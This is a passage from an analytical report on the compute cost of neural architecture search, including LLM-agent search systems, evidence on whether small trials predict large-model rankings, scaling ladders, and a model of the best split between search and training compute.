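- ASI-Arch trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens each, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per trial.
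- Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, and the team retrained about 150 with 340 million parameters.
- At that size, 105 designs beat the human baselines, and Xu and colleagues call these "state-of-the-art".
- The team trained five of them with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

By the six-FLOP rule, a small trial took about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP and a run with 1.3 billion parameters took about 1.2 × 10^20. All the trials at the two smaller sizes together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a little over 4 times as much as one of the largest runs. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. If the half not spent on the smallest trials went to the larger models, a GPU-hour on a small trial did at most a quarter as much computation as a GPU-hour on a large one. This is one rough measurement of k, the quantity in the previous section for which no AI company has published a figure.

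The paper's performance claims need more caution than its counts. Xu and colleagues first titled it *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players, but have since dropped that title. The best design beat DeltaNet, a human design, by 0.97 points on an average of 14 tests, while Mamba2, also a human design, beat it by 0.34. The average gain of the top design and the four others compared with it was 0.56. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original in the same comparison, although it had scored higher at 340 million parameters. Differences of this size may well be noise.

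The five designs also train more slowly than DeltaNet, processing 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens per second, and need 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. Since Xu and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, the new designs got more chip time, and a comparison at equal cost would shrink or remove their lead. Xu and colleagues also report that the number of discoveries grows almost in proportion to compute, but their graph counts designs that beat a fixed baseline, which is a much weaker result than steady improvement of the best design. Only Xu and colleagues ran tests at larger scale.

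AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is a more general system of the same family. It keeps a population of programs, which can describe architectures or other things, and uses a language model to mutate them. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, an open-source coding agent similar to AlphaEvolve. Each system made 120 attempts, and OpenEvolve produced a valid design in 8 percent of them, compared with 37 percent for ASI-Arch. OpenEvolve's best training loss was 0.9 percent below DeltaNet's, while ASI-Arch's was 6.4 percent below. The comparison suggests that general-purpose evolution wastes many trials on code that breaks the rules of the task, although Xu and colleagues created one of the two systems and did not test AlphaEvolve itself.

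### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a much simpler system in March 2026. An AI agent edits the training program of a small language model, trains the model for up to five minutes, keeps the edit if the score improves, and otherwise reverts it. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to *Auto-research*, by the newsletter writer adlrocha, the time to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight H100s, which is a compute multiplier of 1.12.

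The amount of compute the search used depends on how many GPUs it ran on. Seven hundred five-minute trials would take 58 hours one after another, but the search lasted two days, so some must have ended early or run in parallel. Over two days, one GPU provides 48 GPU-hours and eight provide 384. The commentary site Garry's List describes another of Karpathy's searches that used eight. The improved final run takes 14.4 GPU-hours, so the search used between 3 and 27 times as much compute as that run. Each later run of that size saves less than 2 GPU-hours, so it would take roughly 30 to 220 of them to save as much compute as the search used. A single run of a few thousand GPU-hours would also save that much, if the 11 percent saving held at that scale.

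Karpathy did the check on the larger model himself. He called such gains "fragile" because some gains from one session did not reappear in the next. The agent also scores hundreds of edits against the same validation data, so a few will look good by luck.

It is unclear how much of this compute goes to architecture search. *AutoScientists* (2026) ran a team of agents on Karpathy's task for 75 experiments and kept seven improvements. One halved the amount of text processed per update, which doubled the number of updates, and another simplified a step in the optimizer. Neither changed the architecture. To separate the effect of architecture changes from that of training settings, *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) uses a second agent that has the same budget of about 100 trials but may change only training settings. Without such a control, a forecaster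 should count the compute as general experiment compute rather than architecture search.

Conventional search can still improve an architecture designed by a language model. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), language models propose candidates, and each candidate trains for 30 percent of its planned epochs, up to a limit of one GPU-hour. The best eight then train in full, and a conventional search swaps parts of the winner. On one image task, this search cut the error from 45.1 to 38.7 percent. Both figures are for the task on which the search ran, and they aren't evidence about larger models.

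### A search with equal compute for every design

The most careful of these studies is *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), which used 16 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a background in a different discipline. A selection rule chose which agent would propose the next design by adding each agent's recent average reward to a bonus for those with few attempts so far. Two reviewers could reject a proposal before it used any training compute. Of 80 proposals, 63 led to a trained model.

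Liu and colleagues gave each design the same FLOP, so an architecture that needed more compute per token trained on less text. They also rejected any design whose training steps took 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. These rules address the main weakness of ASI-Arch. Liu and colleagues trained 63 trial models with 150 million parameters each, using about 1.35 × 10^19 FLOP per model, or 8.5 × 10^20 in total. Training the winning design at 1.3 billion parameters took about 7.8 × 10^20 FLOP, so the trials used about 1.1 times as much compute as the final run.

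At the larger size, the winner's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.74, against 16.05 for the baseline. It also led by almost 2 points in common-sense reasoning, where it had trailed slightly at the smaller size, and by 0.4 points in retrieving facts from a long text, down from 4 points at the smaller size. The gains on these tests are modest, and again only the inventors have checked them.

Their comparisons also bear on the old question about random search, because the choice of what to try seems to matter here. Giving the agents turns in a fixed order lowered the best score from 1.04 to 0.76, and removing the disciplinary backgrounds lowered it to 0.54, even though both searches trained slightly more models. But each figure comes from a single search, and Li and Talwalkar's experience with repeat runs is a reason to wait for more runs.

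N × c also leaves out the compute used to run the searcher itself, which was very little in 2016. Zoph and Le's controller had only 35 units per layer, whereas in this search a leading language model, reasoning at length, wrote every proposal, review and line of code. The ratios for language-model searches all omit this compute, so they are too low by an unknown amount, especially for searches with few trials that each used little compute.

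The ratio of search compute to training compute has fallen from thousands to single digits, partly because trials now take less compute and partly because researchers now test winners in larger runs. It could fall much further. With a final run of 10^26 FLOP, the 63 trials would take less than a hundred-thousandth of the budget, provided that the architecture that wins at 150 million parameters also wins at the scale of the final run. For the CIFAR-10 searches, except the one in the first row, the table divides search compute by 1.5 GPU-days, the compute for one full training run. For ASI-Arch and the GPT-6 Astra team, it divides search compute by the compute for one training run of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

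| Search | Trials | Cost per trial | Search-to-training ratio | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 2016 | 12,800 | 21–42 GPU-hours | about 1,300, if the final run cost ten trials | 3.65% error, against 3.74% for a similar human design |
| Evolution (Real and colleagues) | about 19,000 (estimate) | 4 GPU-hours (assumed) | about 2,100 | 2.55% error, against 2.65% for NASNet |
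| ENAS | one shared network | under 16 GPU-hours in total | 0.3, or 4 in a careful rerun | 2.89% error |
| DARTS | 4 searches | 1 GPU-day per search | about 3 | 2.76% error |
| Random with early stopping | over 700 | 19 GPU-minutes | 6 | 3.03% error |
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 small, about 150 larger | 5.6 GPU-hours (small) | about 4 | 0.97 points over DeltaNet |
| Autoresearch | 700 | up to 5 minutes | 3–27 | 11% less training time |
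| GPT-6 Astra team | 63 | 1.35 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.1 | perplexity 15.74, against 16.05 |

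## Checking whether small trials predict large models

Developers run small trials to predict how designs will perform in a large run. If designs that do well at 150 million parameters are no more likely than others to do well in the final run, a developer might as well pick one at random and put the whole budget into training. If small trials always find the right design, the search can use very little of the budget. The evidence mostly falls between these extremes. How well trials predict the final run depends on what the developer is changing, how much smaller the trials are, and how close the designs are to one another.

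### Rank correlation

Small models nearly always perform worse than large ones. This does no harm to the choice of a design as long as the best small model and the best large model share the same design, so what matters is the order. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. For Spearman's version, rank n designs by their small-scale results, rank them again by their large-scale results, and let d be the difference between a design's two ranks. Then

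ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

A rank correlation between how designs place in small trials and how they place as large models is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs of designs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Small trials therefore pick the better of two randomly chosen designs with probability (1 + τ)/2. The formula for the best split in the next section takes a correlation of this kind as an input.

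Researchers usually compare language models by their loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Loss tends to fall smoothly as training compute grows, along a curve called a scaling law:

loss = E + h × (compute)^(−α)

E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, h is the height of the curve above the floor, and the exponent α determines how steeply the curve falls. Here are four invented designs, with compute in units of 10^20 FLOP.

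| Design | h | α | Loss above floor at 10^20 FLOP | Rank | Loss above floor at 10^26 FLOP | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.00 | 0.040 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.58 | 2 |
| X | 1.05 | 0.050 | 1.05 | 2 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Y | 1.20 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 3 | 0.64 | 3 |
| Z | 1.30 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 4 | 0.70 | 4 |

The curves for W and X cross at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so W performs better in any smaller trial and X in any larger one. Only those two designs swap places, so the rank correlation ρ is 0.8 and five of the six pairs are in the right order. The developer still chooses the wrong design, which shows that a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee finding the best one. In the small trials W looks about 2.7 times as efficient as X, but at the scale of the final run W would need about 9 times as much compute to match X.

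Rankings can also change by chance, because two runs of the same design with different random starting values get slightly different scores. Repeating trials at the same size reduces this noise, but only trials at other sizes can show whether two designs' curves cross.

### Early evidence on transformer designs

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rewrote more than 40 published modifications of the transformer in a single codebase. Their standard model had 223 million parameters. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text with the same settings, then trained it further on language understanding, summarization and question answering. In a separate test, they trained each variant to translate English into German.

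Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions were mainly small changes such as a new activation function, designs with more parameters or slower training, and designs that came from the codebase used for the tests. The Evolved Transformer, the winner of Google's expensive 2019 search, did slightly worse than the plain transformer, with a loss of 1.863 compared with 1.838 and a translation score of 26.58 BLEU compared with 26.62. It used 11 percent fewer operations but ran more slowly.

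Narang and colleagues considered whether they had made mistakes. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. The best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the plain transformer's 2.182.

These models were all roughly similar in scale, so the study measures transfer between codebases and tasks, not between small and large models. It is still relevant to a search because a developer's trial code and settings rarely match those of the final run exactly. The study also shows that perplexity is an imperfect guide to usefulness, with a rank correlation with task scores of 0.87 for language understanding, 0.80 for summarization and 0.69 for question answering.

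Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, tested the effect of scale directly by training more than 100 models of ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, for the same number of steps on the same text. The table gives the losses for five of the architectures. The column headings are the plain transformer's parameter counts. The other designs have different counts, and the Switch Transformer's are very different.

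| Architecture | 16M | 60M | 223M | 738M | 2.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Mixture of Softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer is slightly ahead of the plain transformer at the smallest size and clearly behind at the largest. Its early lead may not be real, since it is only 0.02 and the model used 8 percent more computation at that size. Its deficit at the largest size is more convincing, because it did worse despite using 12 percent more computation. Performer is a linear-attention design, the type most of the language-model search systems have worked on. Its loss fell by 0.07 between 223 and 738 million parameters, half as much as the plain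 transformer's.

Seven of the ten architectures have results at both the smallest and the largest size, and the rank correlation between the two sets of losses is 0.27. Most of the disagreement comes from the Switch Transformer, which sends each token through only part of the network. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled up its largest version badly. For the other six architectures, the correlation with the largest size is 0.75 when the trials use the smallest size and 0.99 when they use the middle size. The smallest plain transformer takes about 2 percent as much compute as the largest, and the middle one about 18 percent. The architectures were not compared at equal compute. For example, the largest Mixture of Softmaxes model used 76 percent more than the plain transformer.

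A good design can also do badly in a large run because its settings are wrong. The wrong setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, because its best value normally changes as a network gets wider. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to adjust the starting parameters and learning rates with width so that the best settings for a small network stay close to the best for a large one. A developer can then tune the small network and use the same settings for the large one. This removes one cause of misleading trials, but one architecture's lead over another may still shrink or disappear in larger models.

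### Newer tests of transfer

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters. They compared average accuracy on 12 tests and ran the standard model three times to measure the noise. The standard deviation was about 0.2 percentage points, and six modifications beat the standard model by more than twice that. With so many comparisons, a few modifications will pass this threshold by luck, and only two of the six remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

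Zhao and colleagues then retrained 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters, using the same settings and amount of text, so each run took about 2.5 times as much compute. Training broke down for three of them. One was HybridNorm, which rearranges the steps that keep a network's internal values in a stable range. It had been one of the two clear winners at the smaller size, but it failed in all three attempts at the larger one. Of the other nine modifications, seven still beat the standard model and two were still worse.

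The seven designs ranked differently at the larger size. Softpick, the best design at 1.2 billion parameters, came sixth of the seven at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27, although the scores they publish give −0.43. With only seven designs, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Adding the two bad designs changes the correlation calculated from the published scores to +0.33, so the figure depends heavily on how varied the candidates are.

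Noise probably explains much of this reshuffling. At the smaller size, four of the seven designs scored within 0.08 points of one another, less than half the standard deviation. One trial of each design was enough to rule out the bad ones but not to rank the good ones.

The choice of measurement matters too. A design that replaces the usual attention weights with a sigmoid function had a loss only 2.4 percent above the standard model's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower, so a developer who screened designs by loss alone could easily have kept it.

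The largest experiment of this kind compared training text, not architectures. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would be better at 1 billion about 80 percent of the time, which corresponds to a τ of 0.6. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

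Each model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so by the six-FLOP rule a trial with 150 million parameters takes about 2 percent of the compute of the full-size run. Trying all 25 collections once at that size would take a little over half the compute of one full-size run. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the probability given to the correct answer, instead of by whether the model chose it, they predicted more than 80 percent of comparisons on several tests with 0.01 percent of the compute. Results on other tests were hard to predict from trials of any size. Since every model had the same basic architecture, the experiment can't measure how often the ranking of architectures changes between small and large models.

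A small trial can also rank two designs correctly but give a badly wrong estimate of the advantage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The transformer's gain grew from roughly eightfold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and, even for an older style of transformer, 352-fold at 2023 levels. The last figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates from models with under 30 million parameters to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. By contrast, the paper finds that refinements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed the slope of its curve, so small trials should give a fair idea of their value.

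A developer relying on the smallest of these trials would therefore have picked the transformer over the LSTM, but would have underestimated its eventual advantage by a factor of about 45. The trial would have been good enough for choosing a design, but a poor basis for deciding how much compute to spend on the search. The paper also raises the possibility of designs that do worse at small scale and better at large scale. A developer would reject these designs after small trials and might never find out that they were better at large scale.

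### How much compute known innovations took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, two models whose developers published the details. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper. These are six of the architectural innovations.

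| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.00004% |
| RMSNorm (normalization) | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.0001% |
| SwiGLU (activation function) | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.0006% |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 0.002% |
| DeepSeekMoE (partial use of the network) | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.12% |
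| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 0.16% |

Nine of the 36 changes took negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can test without training a whole model. About half took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. RMSNorm and SwiGLU did well in Narang and colleagues' tests at 223 million parameters, years before Meta used both in Llama 3. So at least some small trials have identified changes that lasted.

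Barnett calls his totals a lower bound on researchers' compute. They leave out failed and unpublished experiments and most of the later work to check that an idea works at scale, which can take more compute than the original research. The experiments in the paper on fill-in-the-middle, a training method, used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's own test of the method used another 8.6 × 10^22. The list also contains only ideas that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others looked equally good in small trials and then failed.

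### Scaling ladders

The usual remedy is to train each design at several sizes, fit a scaling law to the results and extrapolate to the final run. Researchers call this series of runs a ladder. The scaling law above has three unknowns, so the fit needs at least three runs. Each size also needs sensible training settings, or the curve will partly reflect bad tuning. Magnusson and colleagues used a program that produces these settings for any model size and amount of training text.

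A ladder of trials at increasing compute can reveal that one design will overtake another at a larger scale. For example, between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, the loss above the floor falls from 1.00 to 0.91 for a hypothetical design W and from 1.05 to 0.94 for a second, X. W has the lower loss in both trials, but the gap is narrowing, and extending the two curves shows where X would overtake W.

Extrapolation magnifies errors. If the developer overestimates X's exponent by 0.01, its prediction for 10^26 FLOP will be about 13 percent too low when extrapolated from 10^20 FLOP, but only about 2 percent too low from 10^25. This is the argument for including a large trial, although the largest trial also uses nearly all the compute spent on trials.

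| Rung, as a share of the final run | FLOP, for a final run of 10^26 | Share of the ladder's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10^22 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10^23 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10^24 | 9% |
| 10% | 10^25 | 90% |
| Total: 11.11% | 1.11 × 10^25 | 100% |

The largest trial takes as much compute as 1,000 of the smallest. Without it, the trials together use only 1.1 percent as much compute as the final run, but the developer has to extrapolate by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

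Full ladders for four designs would take 44 percent as much compute as the final run, so the search would need to find a multiplier of 1.44 to break even. The developer can reduce this by using successive halving again, with larger models in place of longer training. Running all four designs on the lower three rungs and only the best two on the top one lowers the total to 24 percent and the break-even multiplier to 1.24.

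Real ladders have often used much less compute. Barnett estimates 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP for the experiments behind DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law and 6.6 × 10^22 for Llama 3's. Each is about 1 percent or less of a 10^25 FLOP training run. The developers used these ladders mainly to find the right balance between model size and the amount of training text. A developer comparing architectures would need a ladder for each design.

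Small trials can also mislead. An earlier scaling law, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, recommended too little training text for large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites later work that attributes this partly to the small size of the test models. The law's recommendations were about as good as Chinchilla's at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but grew worse at larger sizes. The paper estimates that following the law at 2023 compute levels would have wasted a factor of 3.7 in compute.

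Ladders don't always beat simpler methods. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to predict which training text would produce the better large model. None was more accurate than ranking the texts at a single model size with the same compute. If the curves for different texts run roughly parallel, fitting their slopes adds noise and little information. Ladders should be more useful for comparing architectures, whose slopes differ more, but a similar experiment would have to confirm this.

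### Whether cheap trials are enough

Barnett's figures are good evidence that small trials are enough for most choices. He asked how much a legal limit on compute would slow research, and concluded that even a cap at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations on his list. He added that researchers under such a cap would use their compute more carefully, so the real effect would be smaller. Zhao and colleagues' results also support relying on small trials, because every modification that finished training at the larger size had an effect in the same direction as at the smaller size. Most changes to a transformer are small refinements, and a developer who adopts a slightly worse one loses little.

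The opposing view is that important choices need to be tested close to full scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that finding out whether an algorithm scales well often takes a lot of compute, and gives this as the reason most of AI companies' compute spending goes to experiments. It also notes that OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than most, developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The spending figures fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they don't show what the experiments were for. The transformer doesn't fit either view neatly, because its inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but much of its value appeared only in far larger runs.

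HybridNorm is better evidence for large tests, because the fault that ruined it at 3 billion parameters had not appeared at 1.2 billion. A test at a tenth of the final run's size saves compute on average if it has more than a 10 percent chance of preventing the complete loss of that run. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 3 of 12 modifications broke down at the larger size, though different settings might have saved some of them. HybridNorm failed within the first 8 percent of its planned training, so a developer monitoring the run would have lost much less than a full run. A design that trains normally but ends up slightly worse is harder to catch. Tay and colleagues advise caution about using a design that drastically changes attention in an expensive run.

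A forecaster needs to know whether the necessary size of a trial is fixed or grows with the final run. If 10^22 FLOP per trial is always enough, 1,000 trials take 10 percent as much compute as a final run of 10^26 FLOP and only 0.1 percent as much as one of 10^28 FLOP. Search then becomes a negligible part of the compute used for very large models. If each trial has to be 1 percent of the final run, 1,000 trials take ten times as much compute as the final run at any scale.

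The historical trend lies between the two. Barnett finds that, leaving out negligible cases, the compute used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. At those rates, the published experiments shrink by nearly 40 percent a year relative to the models that use their results. Total testing may not be shrinking as fast, because Barnett's count leaves out most of the later large-scale tests.

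## Calculating the best split of a fixed budget

How much compute a developer should devote to search depends on how fast extra search improves the design. No large AI company has published that relationship, but a simple model shows which quantities matter and roughly how much. The model is illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to a real company's accounts.

Let S be the compute spent on search, which leaves C − S for the final run. Suppose that search gives a compute multiplier of

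(S/S₀)^b

S₀ is the amount of search behind the baseline design, so spending S₀ gives a multiplier of 1. The search exponent b measures the returns to search. With b = 0.2, doubling the search improves efficiency by 15 percent, and ten times as much search improves it by about 60 percent. Effective compute is

(S/S₀)^b × (C − S)

To find the best S, take the logarithm, which peaks in the same place, and set its slope to zero. This gives

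b/S = 1/(C − S)

so S = b × (C − S), and the best search share is

S/C = b/(1 + b)

A 1 percent increase in search compute raises the multiplier by b percent and shrinks the final run by S/(C − S) percent. The split is best when these two percentages are equal, which happens when search uses b times as much compute as the final run. The table shows this calculation for C = 10^26 FLOP, S₀ = 10^23 FLOP and b = 0.2.

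| Search share | Multiplier | Final run (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 9.9 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 17% (best) | 2.8 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 7.0 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 90% | 3.9 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.4 × 10^26 |

Any search share from 10 to 25 percent comes within 3 percent of the maximum effective compute, so the developer doesn't need to know b precisely. But a 1 percent share loses about a third of the achievable effective compute, and a 90 percent share loses more than four fifths. A 90 percent share leaves only a tenth of the budget for training, so the design would have to be 10 times as efficient as the baseline to break even, and it is only 3.9 times as efficient.

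Neither C nor S₀ affects the best share. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but if all three companies faced the same b, they should all have devoted the same share to search. S₀ does matter when the budget is small, because below about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in this example, a developer would do better to skip the search and train the baseline design. Above that, effective compute at the best split grows as C^(1 + b), so a budget ten times as large gives about 16 times the effective compute.

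*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule behind this result. A firm that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to the input's elasticity, which is the percentage increase in output from 1 percent more of that input. In this model, the elasticity is 1 for the final run and b for search.

### More trials or larger ones

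The exponent depends partly on how well the developer uses S. *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) describes how a search can drop good designs too early if it tries many on small budgets, or waste compute on poor designs if it tries few on large budgets.

A second illustrative model puts numbers on this choice. Suppose the logarithms of the designs' multipliers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that scores in small trials have a correlation ρ with results at full scale. A design that scores z standard deviations above average in its trial will then, on average, have a log multiplier ρ × σ × z above the mean. If the developer picks the top scorer of N trials, z is on average the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, m(N). The typical gain over an average design is therefore

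gain = exp(ρ × σ × m(N))

The expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. The table sets σ = ln 1.5, so a design one standard deviation above average is 1.5 times as efficient.

| Trials | Gain at ρ = 0.5 | Gain at ρ = 0.7 | Gain at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

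With 10^25 FLOP for search, a developer could run 100 trials of 10^23 FLOP or 10,000 trials of 10^21. If the larger trials have a correlation of 0.9 and the smaller ones 0.5, the larger trials produce a gain of 2.5 and the smaller ones 2.2. The smaller trials would produce the higher gain if their correlation were above 0.59. The 80 percent success rate that Magnusson and colleagues found for training text corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8, and their trials used 2 percent as much compute as the full-size run.

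The expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of trials, N, so each additional trial helps less. At a correlation of 0.9, going from 100 to 1,000 trials is equivalent to a search exponent of about 0.12, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 to one of 0.10. If each trial uses 10^23 FLOP and the total budget is 10^26 FLOP, effective compute peaks at about 115 trials, which use 11 to 12 percent of the budget.

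*Data Mixture Optimization* (2025), which concerns the choice of training text, raises the possibility of combining many small models with full-size runs that are stopped early. In the illustrative model, developers do well by combining small and larger trials. Suppose a developer spends half of its 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 small trials and half on larger trials of the best 50 designs. These 50 are on average 1.3 standard deviations better than an ordinary design, and choosing the best of them adds about 1.7 more. The final gain is about 3.5, well above the 2.5 and 2.2 from using a single size. This assumes that errors in the two rounds are unrelated. If something makes a design look too good at both sizes, the second round won't catch it.

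Statisticians call this kind of problem fixed-budget best-arm identification. A gambler has a fixed number of pulls to find out which of several slot machines pays best, and winnings along the way don't count. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) treats each candidate model as a machine and each pull as some more training, then applies successive halving, which drops the weakest candidates in rounds.

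*Hyperband* (2016) explains why this saves compute. If a design will end up with a higher loss than the best one, the search can rule it out once its current loss is within half that difference of its final loss. A design that will end up 0.10 worse has to be trained until its loss is within 0.05 of its final value, while one that will end up 0.01 worse has to get within 0.005. If the developer gives all designs equal compute, each one gets as much as the hardest comparison needs.

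A developer that doesn't know how much search it needs can start with a small budget and keep doubling it. The 2015 paper shows that this takes at most twice the budget that would have been enough. But these methods only divide a given search budget among designs and leave out the final run, so they can't determine how large the search budget should be. The same is true of *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), which divides a fixed budget among models to fit a scaling law.

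### Allowing for the cost of tuning

Testing one design may take many training runs, because bad settings make a good design look bad. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. With 4 configurations at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64 they saw one clearly, and with 256 they could fit it accurately. Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of configurations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

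The amount of tuning needed depends on how many settings effectively matter. Lourie and colleagues show that if this effective number is γ, the gap between the best of M runs and the best possible result shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). If 100 runs are enough when γ is 2, about 14 are enough when γ is 1, and about 860 when γ is 3.

They use this to divide a tuning budget across model sizes. The best number of runs at each size is proportional to

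(h / (γ × cost per run))^(γ/(γ + 2))

where h measures how strongly an error at that size distorts the prediction for the larger target model. In their example, most runs are at the smallest size but most of the compute goes to the largest. If a run at the top size costs 16 times as much as one at the size below, the top size gets half as many runs and 8 times as much compute. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested this allocation in a real experiment.

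Small runs use so little compute that a developer can tune heavily with a small part of its budget. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. They tried 128 to 512 configurations of each design at each of three sizes. The whole comparison used about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters each, on the order of 10^21 FLOP. A developer with 10^26 FLOP could repeat it 10,000 times with a tenth of its budget.

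Trials near the size of the final model can take a large share of the compute budget. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) considers five runs at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of full scale. If the model and its data shrink in the same proportion, the five runs take 55 percent as much compute as a full-scale run, so testing two designs this way takes more compute than the final run.

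### Published estimates of the returns to research

No published estimate measures b directly. The closest comes from *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which uses data on compute and researchers to estimate how much each contributes to progress in computer vision. For image classification, it puts the elasticity of capital, measured by compute, at 0.11 to 0.14 and the elasticity of human capital at 0.25 to 0.35.

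*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 0.14 for the response of software progress to research spending, with an upper value of 1. The 0.14 is the product of two rough numbers, 0.4 for the response of progress to human effort on the chess program Stockfish and 0.35 for the response of research labor to money.

Other estimates are higher, but they cover all research effort, including people. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) finds a return of 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data, meaning that efficiency grows 0.825 percent for each 1 percent growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues get a return of about 1 for AI, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year.

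| Estimate | Inputs covered | Value | Best search share if b had this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, image classification | compute | 0.11–0.14 | 10–12% |
| *GATE* | spending | 0.14 | 12% |
| *Estimating Idea Production*, chess | all research effort | 0.825 | 45% |
| *Estimating Idea Production*, computer vision | all research effort | 0.82–2.42 | 45–71% |
| *Estimating Idea Production*, reinforcement learning | all research effort | 0.46–3.67 | 31–79% |
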